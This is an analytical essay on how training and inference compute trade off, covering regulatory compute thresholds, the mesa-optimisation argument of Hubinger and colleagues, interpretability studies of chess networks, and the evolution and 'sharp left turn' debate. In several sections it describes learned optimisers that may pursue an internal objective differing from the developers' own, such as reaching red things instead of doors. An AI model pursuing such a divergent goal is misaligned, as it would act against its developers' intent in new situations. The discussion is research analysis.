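Several laws use training compute to determine which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold for general-purpose models "with systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did a Biden administration executive order that has since been rescinded. Llama 3 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeds the European threshold but not the Californian one.

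Such a threshold assumes that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do. Ord objects that a model trained with less compute than the threshold can make up the difference by using more at inference. In an earlier version of the analysis, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he suggested, as a rule of thumb, adding 0.7 of an order of magnitude to a model's training compute for every order of magnitude of extra inference compute. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. Few people could afford that much inference for every task, but some could afford it for an important one.

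In that February 2025 version, Ord wrote that this threatened to break the whole approach, but by October he had softened the claim. Models above the threshold also benefit from extra inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be those with the most training compute. With most methods, more inference also stops helping at some point, although OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its small predecessor o1-mini.

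Ruiloba Portilla wrote a reply, expressing his own views, during a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. He compared models' published benchmark scores with the number of tokens they used to get them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70%, while those with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. He puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14, which is about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in FLOP is probably smaller, because under the square-root rule a model with a tenth of the training compute uses about a third as much compute per token. It would therefore need only four to five times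 as much inference compute.

Ruiloba Portilla's rate is close to Ord's. At 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for each order of magnitude of training compute, matching a model with 1,000 times the training compute would take about 16,000 times the inference compute, compared with Ord's 10,000. They disagree about whether the trade-off holds over so large a range. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off as models use more tokens, whichever half-year the models were released in, and models with more training compute score higher at any number of tokens. He concludes that thresholds remain workable if regulators allow for some gain from inference.

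His comparisons mix models from different years and companies, so some of what looks like an effect of training compute may come from better methods. Two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a cleaner comparison. The larger took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher throughout. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from each additional token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more per token. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens at which scores peak has also generally grown over time. A tenfold gap in training compute therefore looks easy to close with inference, but a thousandfold gap does not, at least so far.

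Overtraining distorts the thresholds in the other direction. A compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP stays under the European threshold, but a model a quarter of its size needs so much extra training to match its quality that it exceeds the threshold.

Ord lists several ways to adapt. Regulators could set a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rule less clear, and clarity is the main merit of a threshold. They could also test what models can do when given a large inference budget. Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, developers are already asked to take inference compute into account. The Act also lets the EU's AI Office designate a model based on its capabilities, an option California does not have under SB 53.

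Inference used before release to produce rollouts or training data counts towards a model's training compute, so a model that used enough of it would cross the European threshold. But the threshold triggers oversight only when the developer places the model on the EU market. A company could use a much stronger model internally for months without anyone outside knowing, so Ord recommends requiring companies to disclose their systems' current capabilities and their near-term plans for improving them.

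## Compute spent selecting a model and compute the model has when it runs

A developer can train a chess network until it picks good moves without searching, or can give a weaker network time to compare continuations before each move. The two systems may play equally well, as Jones found with Hex, but most of the work of choosing moves happens during training in the first system, while much of it happens during the game in the second.

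Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, is a form of outer selection, which shapes a system from outside by keeping the changes that improve its score, much as natural selection shapes animals. A system's behavior in situations not covered in training depends partly on how much of the problem outer selection solves in advance and how much the finished system works out when it runs. Rules of thumb tuned during training are reliable only in the kinds of situations they were tuned for. A system that searches can immediately find a high-scoring action in a new situation, but it may score actions by a different standard from the one its developers used.

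### The argument from the cost of training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when training would produce a model that is itself an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A trained model that does search is a learned optimiser, which they call a mesa-optimiser. Its objective can differ from the one used in training. For example, if every door in an agent's training mazes is red, the agent may learn to reach red things instead of doors.

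Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Picking the best of 1,024 options takes 10 bits, and an eleventh bit requires comparing another 1,024. They assume that each level of performance takes a minimum number of bits, which can come from training or from the running model. Since developers at the time used vastly more compute to train a model than to run it, they expected training to supply most of the bits and to produce a network of highly tuned heuristics.

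Training compute is spread over all the kinds of situation a model has to deal with, so comparing the total with the compute for a single use is not enough. Training Llama 3 8B took 45 billion times as much compute as a 1,000-token answer. If the model's tasks fell into 45 billion kinds with nothing in common, training would have used only as much compute on each kind as the model uses on one answer. For a run of 10 million tokens, the two amounts are equal at 4.5 million kinds. Real tasks have a great deal in common, so these figures greatly overstate how thinly training compute is spread.

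### A toy model of the division

Hubinger and colleagues put the effect of diversity into a formula. Training supplies P bits of selection, and the environment contains M kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. (They write N for M.) Building a model that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. The remainder goes into tuning and has to be divided among all M kinds, while the model can direct its own x bits at whichever situation it faces. Each situation therefore gets

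(P − f(x))/M + x

bits in total, and training should arrive at the x that makes this largest.

The paper leaves f unspecified. Suppose that P is 1,000 and that any internal search takes 300 bits to set up plus 5x² bits for its strength. The 300 bits reflect the paper's remark that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves the score at all.

| Kinds of situation (M) | Bits per situation from tuning alone | Bits per situation with the best internal search | Bits from the search itself (x) |
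|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 20 | 16.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

Tuned heuristics outperform the learned optimiser when there are 10 or 50 kinds of situation. The learned optimiser does better above about 77 kinds, including at 100 and 1,000, because the tuning is then divided among too many of them.

More training does not move that point. With 100 kinds of situation and 100,000 bits of selection instead of 1,000, tuning alone gives each situation 1,000 bits and the best internal search gives 1,002. The search still adds two bits, but they now matter little. With 1,000 kinds, the extra training allows a much better search, and x rises from 11.8 to 100. In this model, a large training budget makes internal search less important in a narrow environment but allows more of it in a diverse one.

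Hubinger and colleagues call some of the model's assumptions questionable. The number of situations depends on how finely one divides them. The model also assumes that building a search is equally hard however diverse the environment is. The assumption that situations share nothing probably fits language worst, because a grammatical rule learned once helps with every text. If 1,000 kinds of situation fall into 20 families that each need only one policy, M is really 20 and heuristics again do better than search.

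The formula also has no term for compute. P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. Hubinger and colleagues mention in a footnote that the model's computing power sets an upper limit on x, so the compute available when the model runs affects the formula through that limit.

### Whether cheap serving discourages internal search

If training favours models that finish quickly, Hubinger and colleagues expect it to build in more heuristics in advance, so that the model needs less search when it runs. A preference for short descriptions should have the opposite effect. Directions through one long maze take more space to write down than a general method for solving mazes, so pressure to compress can produce a model that searches. Hubinger and colleagues also conjecture, while calling the idea speculative, that the smallest or shallowest circuit able to solve a problem is never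 a learned optimiser.

They do not discuss the cost of serving users. Their argument implies that the pressure to serve models cheaply, which led developers to overtrain small models, might act as a penalty on running time, but this inference holds only partly.

Gradient descent does not optimize for serving cost. The developer fixes the network's size and depth before training, and a dense transformer then does nearly the same amount of arithmetic per token whether or not it searches. The fixed size and depth limit the computation in one forward pass, but training does not reward the model for using less than that limit. A lower limit can still affect when internal search is worthwhile. If the model in the example above can do at most 3 bits of searching, the threshold rises from 77 kinds of situation to 115. Wide, shallow networks answer faster than narrow, deep ones but have a lower limit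 on sequential search.

A developer using reinforcement learning can impose a direct penalty by subtracting a little reward for every token the model writes. If the penalty halves the value of each bit of search, the changeover in the example moves to about 155 kinds.

A smaller, overtrained model has less room for separate rules, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limited capacity to favour compressed policies, which include search. The longer training run also supplies more bits of selection, which can go into tuning or into a better search. Overtraining a smaller model to reduce serving costs could therefore make search more or less likely, and the net effect is unknown. Researchers could test this by looking for signs of search in a small overtrained network and in a larger one that performs equally well.

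### Chess without an explicit search

Hubinger and colleagues gave chess as an example of a task where heuristics alone do not scale. The best chess programs at the time combined a network with a hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that, given reasonable limits on compute, a network able to play well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally.

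In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict a chess engine's estimates of the chance of winning. They had Stockfish 16, a leading engine, search for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took the equivalent of about 8,864 days on one processor. To play, the transformer scores each legal move and picks the one with the highest score.

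The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data. In fast (blitz) games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against people but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues call the higher figure grandmaster level. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids that label because online blitz ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

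Search still adds considerable playing strength. In a tournament among programs, Stockfish with 50 milliseconds per legal move was rated 412 points above the network that had learned from it, so it would be expected to score about 91% against that network. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from games against itself, was rated 440 points higher when it searched 400 positions per move than when it used only its value network.

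| Player | Search at use | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, policy network | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | none | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 positions | yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Many winning moves fell into the same top category, so it sometimes switched between plans and risked a draw. Ruoss and colleagues solved this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked nearly certain to win. In those positions, the otherwise search-free player relied on Stockfish's search.

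A chess program can use a lot of compute even without explicit search. By the 2N rule, scoring 30 legal moves with this network takes about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP, since each evaluation processes 79 tokens. A Leela network with 109 million parameters, which treats the 64 squares as tokens, takes about 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP to evaluate 400 positions, only four times as much. Ruoss and colleagues call their own models impractically slow. Training took roughly 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, as much as choosing four billion moves, and the network learned from searches that Stockfish had already done.

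### Look-ahead inside the network

If the finished network still had to work out future moves for itself, it should contain some trace of this. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for such a trace in Leela's policy network, which has 15 layers and picks a move in one forward pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

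They ran the network on a puzzle and replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from a slightly altered position. Doing this in the tenth layer to the square where the player's move after next would land lowered the odds of the correct move, on average, by as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Doing it to the most sensitive unrelated square had less than a third of that effect on the log-odds. They also found a component that carries information from the square of the later move back to the square of the immediate one. A simple program could predict the later move from the network's internal numbers with 92% accuracy.

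The result applies to selected puzzles with one best line of play, so it shows that the network can look ahead, but not that it relies on look-ahead in most positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to information about positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network processes several lines of play. How far ahead it looks depends strongly on the position.

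Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off which move the network would choose after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first after a middle layer but not after the last one. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues had found was working normally, but later layers shifted the choice towards safer moves, often replacing a sacrifice with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal numbers to counter this shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network seems to contain both a form of look-ahead and tuned preferences that sometimes override its answer.

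Whether this makes Leela a learned optimiser depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Representing future moves is part of a search, but a search must also compare alternatives and keep the best by some objective. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that the computations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. This fits a network that scores each move separately at least as well as one that works through a tree. In one position from the paper, the network gave a probability of 28.8% to a move that delivered checkmate and 35.8% to a weaker move.

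The evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, is closer to the definition. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned to form plans internally without a programmed planner. The plans predicted the long-term effects of its actions and changed what it did, and its method resembled a search running forwards and backwards at once. During training, the agent began to plan as it began to do better with extra test-time compute.

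### Evolution as a comparison

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an example of an outer selection process producing an optimiser. Natural selection tuned plants directly, but it gave animals brains, so they can work out what to do in situations their ancestors never met. Some people who worry about AI go further and expect a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly far exceed what training had been producing, as human abilities came to exceed what evolution had been producing.

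Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution split optimization between genes and learning within a lifetime in a way no AI developer would copy. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion in the time natural selection takes to make one. Nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies, but culture let people keep some of it. Pope estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would still advance about 100,000 times faster than genes. He concludes that the leap in human ability came from retaining some of an enormous amount of learning that had previously been lost, and that AI training has no comparable loss to recover.

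Developers train one large model and keep its parameters, rather than training a new learner from scratch for billions of steps, making one adjustment to the design and deleting the learner. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance using models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. He doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's design and training took as much compute as the final run. He may have underestimated the tuning, since Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. But a developer that uses more compute to choose the design than to do the final run is even further from evolution's pattern, in which the learning within each life vastly outweighs the selection between lives.

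In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz asks why a ratio of billions should be necessary, since an inner learner only has to be better than the outer process at whatever matters. He also argues that if humans had developed slowly and steadily, and had mostly pursued genetic fitness, people would find that reassuring, so the actual outcome must be some evidence the other way. Pope answers that the waste in evolution would have produced the leap whether or not optimisers generally tend to behave like this, so the leap isn't evidence either way about such a tendency.

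Pope's answer works only if his explanation of the human case is right, and there is some biological reason to doubt it. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. If learned behaviour could already pass between generations, its loss at death is not the whole explanation. A small change, such as symbolic language, may have started a second, cultural process of selection in which ideas vary and spread. In that case, nobody knows what the equivalent change in an AI system would be.

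Counting updates may also understate how quickly a running model can learn, since learning from context could outpace training without billions of steps. A language model that reads a new rule in its prompt can often apply it in the next sentence, while gradient descent may need many examples of the rule. But the model loses what it learned from the prompt when the session ends, because its parameters haven't changed. A prompt can also teach only what the model's existing abilities allow.

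In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the program code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to a training run. He argues that automated selection suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are too complicated for people to design. An image classifier meets both conditions, and gradient descent can test versions of it millions of times. A single trial of a learning algorithm may take weeks on a large cluster, which limits what automated selection can produce. Learning algorithms also rest on fairly simple principles, so people design them themselves.

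### Counting steps and counting compute

Pope's ratio compares numbers of steps, but comparing total compute can give the opposite result. In a purely illustrative population of 10,000 animals over a million generations, natural selection takes one step per generation, while each animal makes perhaps a billion updates in its lifetime. But selection works through animals living and reproducing, so all the computation in their brains is arguably part of the compute that selection uses. Counted that way, evolution used ten billion times as much computation as one animal does in its lifetime.

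The inner process can be a billion times larger than the outer one or ten billion times smaller, depending on the unit. The number of steps matters for how quickly each process can change behaviour, while total compute matters for the resources needed to repeat the whole selection.

Reinforcement learning on language models has the same ambiguity. Suppose a model generates 1,000 rollouts of 10,000 tokens each before gradient descent updates its parameters. It has run ten million forward passes for one update, but those passes use only a quarter of the compute if the model is then trained on every token.

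### Compute and information

Neither unit measures how much information the selection process receives. In pretraining, every token provides some. Training Llama 3 8B on one token takes 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The published scaling law gives this model a loss of 1.95 nats per token, so each token carries an average of 2.8 bits that the model had not predicted. Most of that is noise that no model could predict. Subtracting the law's unavoidable loss leaves about 0.4 bits.

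A rollout can use far more compute and provide less information. Generating 10,000 tokens with the same model and then learning from them takes 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. If a program only checks whether the attempt passed, the result provides at most one bit, and an average of 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in 100 attempts. Even at a full bit, the compute per bit is about 5,000 times that of pretraining if only the learnable part of the text counts, and about 37,000 times if all of it counts.

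Bits also differ in value. Knowing whether a program works may be more useful than knowing which synonym an author chose, and reinforcement learning can change a model's behaviour considerably with very little information. Developers can get more information from each attempt by scoring individual steps. The Stockfish estimates are an intermediate case. Each took 50 milliseconds of searching, and Ruoss and colleagues sorted it into one of 128 categories, so it carried at most 7 bits. The result of a finished game is only a win, a draw or a loss, which carries at most 1.6 bits.

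Selection can also act only on what the model tries. Miłosz and colleagues improved a Leela network by having it play against itself without search, with an added term that kept it trying moves it had previously rated as promising. Its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%. In the newly solved puzzles, the original network had already ranked the right move second or third. The improved network solved no new puzzles where the original had given the right move a probability below about 5%. More games might not have helped, because the network would almost never play such moves and so would almost never be rewarded for them.

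In the toy model, P therefore does not grow in proportion to training compute. A developer who moves half the training compute from pretraining to long rollouts may get far fewer bits of selection. But the rollouts also train the model in conditions where it can do a lot of computation before it answers, and where a tendency to search can improve its score.

### Long reasoning, agents and learning after release

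Hubinger and colleagues expected models that can save and recall information to be more likely to develop internal search, because saving intermediate results lets a model do longer computations. Written reasoning also lets a model do this. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it can perform at most 32 successive layers of computation before it writes a token. That token then becomes part of its input, so over 1,000 tokens the chain of computation can be 32,000 layers long. In the toy model, long reasoning raises the maximum value of x.

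Reasoning models weaken the 2019 argument. They still use far less compute on one answer than their training did, but reinforcement learning can reward them for trying an approach, checking it and starting again. Some of the search then takes place in text that people can read. A model that does this may meet the definition of a learned optimiser for the length of a task if it compares options by an objective of its own, but writing out several options is not enough to show that it does.

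An agent that writes 10 million tokens at 10 tokens a second works for eleven and a half days. It can keep notes, run tests and change its plan when a test fails, so much of the information that shapes its behaviour arrives after training. Training has also had few chances to select for good conduct over such long periods. A developer training on whole tasks of this length would wait eleven and a half days for each batch of attempts, and might get one bit of information from each attempt. Behaviour over long tasks therefore probably depends heavily on habits that training selected in shorter ones.

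Deployment data can also be used for training. If a company collects its agents' successes and failures and trains the next version on them, inference becomes part of outer selection. If it does so continually, training and use start to merge. Byrnes considers this a likely path to artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn and reason about almost anything. He compares it to a person working on a problem who learns something in the first five minutes and needs it in the next five. Pope also accepts that AI systems might improve quickly by seeking out useful new training data or by contributing to AI research, though he expects a less abrupt change than human culture brought.

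### When many copies act as one optimiser

Many copies of a model running at once may use more compute than its training did, but that total is a poor measure of how well any one task is done. Suppose 1,000 copies each compare 1,024 options on a different task. Each task gets 10 bits of search, however many other copies are running. If all the copies work on the same task and a reliable test picks the best result, they compare about a million options, which is about 20 bits. Pooling their results therefore adds about 10 bits of search to that task, using 1,000 times the compute.

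Copies of a model can pool results while they work, by exchanging messages or writing to shared files, or afterwards, through training. A message helps only if the other copies can verify it, and training on conversations requires some signal of which answers were good. Extra copies help less on tasks whose steps depend on one another, because no copy can start the second step until one has finished the first.

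Without pooling, a fleet wastes learning somewhat as the animals in Pope's account do. Each copy may work out how a company's software behaves or why a certain repair fails, but it loses this when the session ends. The next copy starts from the same parameters and has to work it out again. Pope's claim that AI has no great store of wasted learning was about training, so it does not cover this case.

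The waste is probably much smaller than evolution's. A model's lifetime inference compute may equal its training compute or be several times larger, but Pope's estimate for evolution was a factor of a billion. Most requests are also routine, and the copies that handle them learn little that the model did not already know. Pooling what copies learn could still bring a noticeable jump in abilities in areas such as programming, where copies solve many new problems and can check the answers. The useful measure in those areas is the number of new, checked results that reach the other copies or the next training run.
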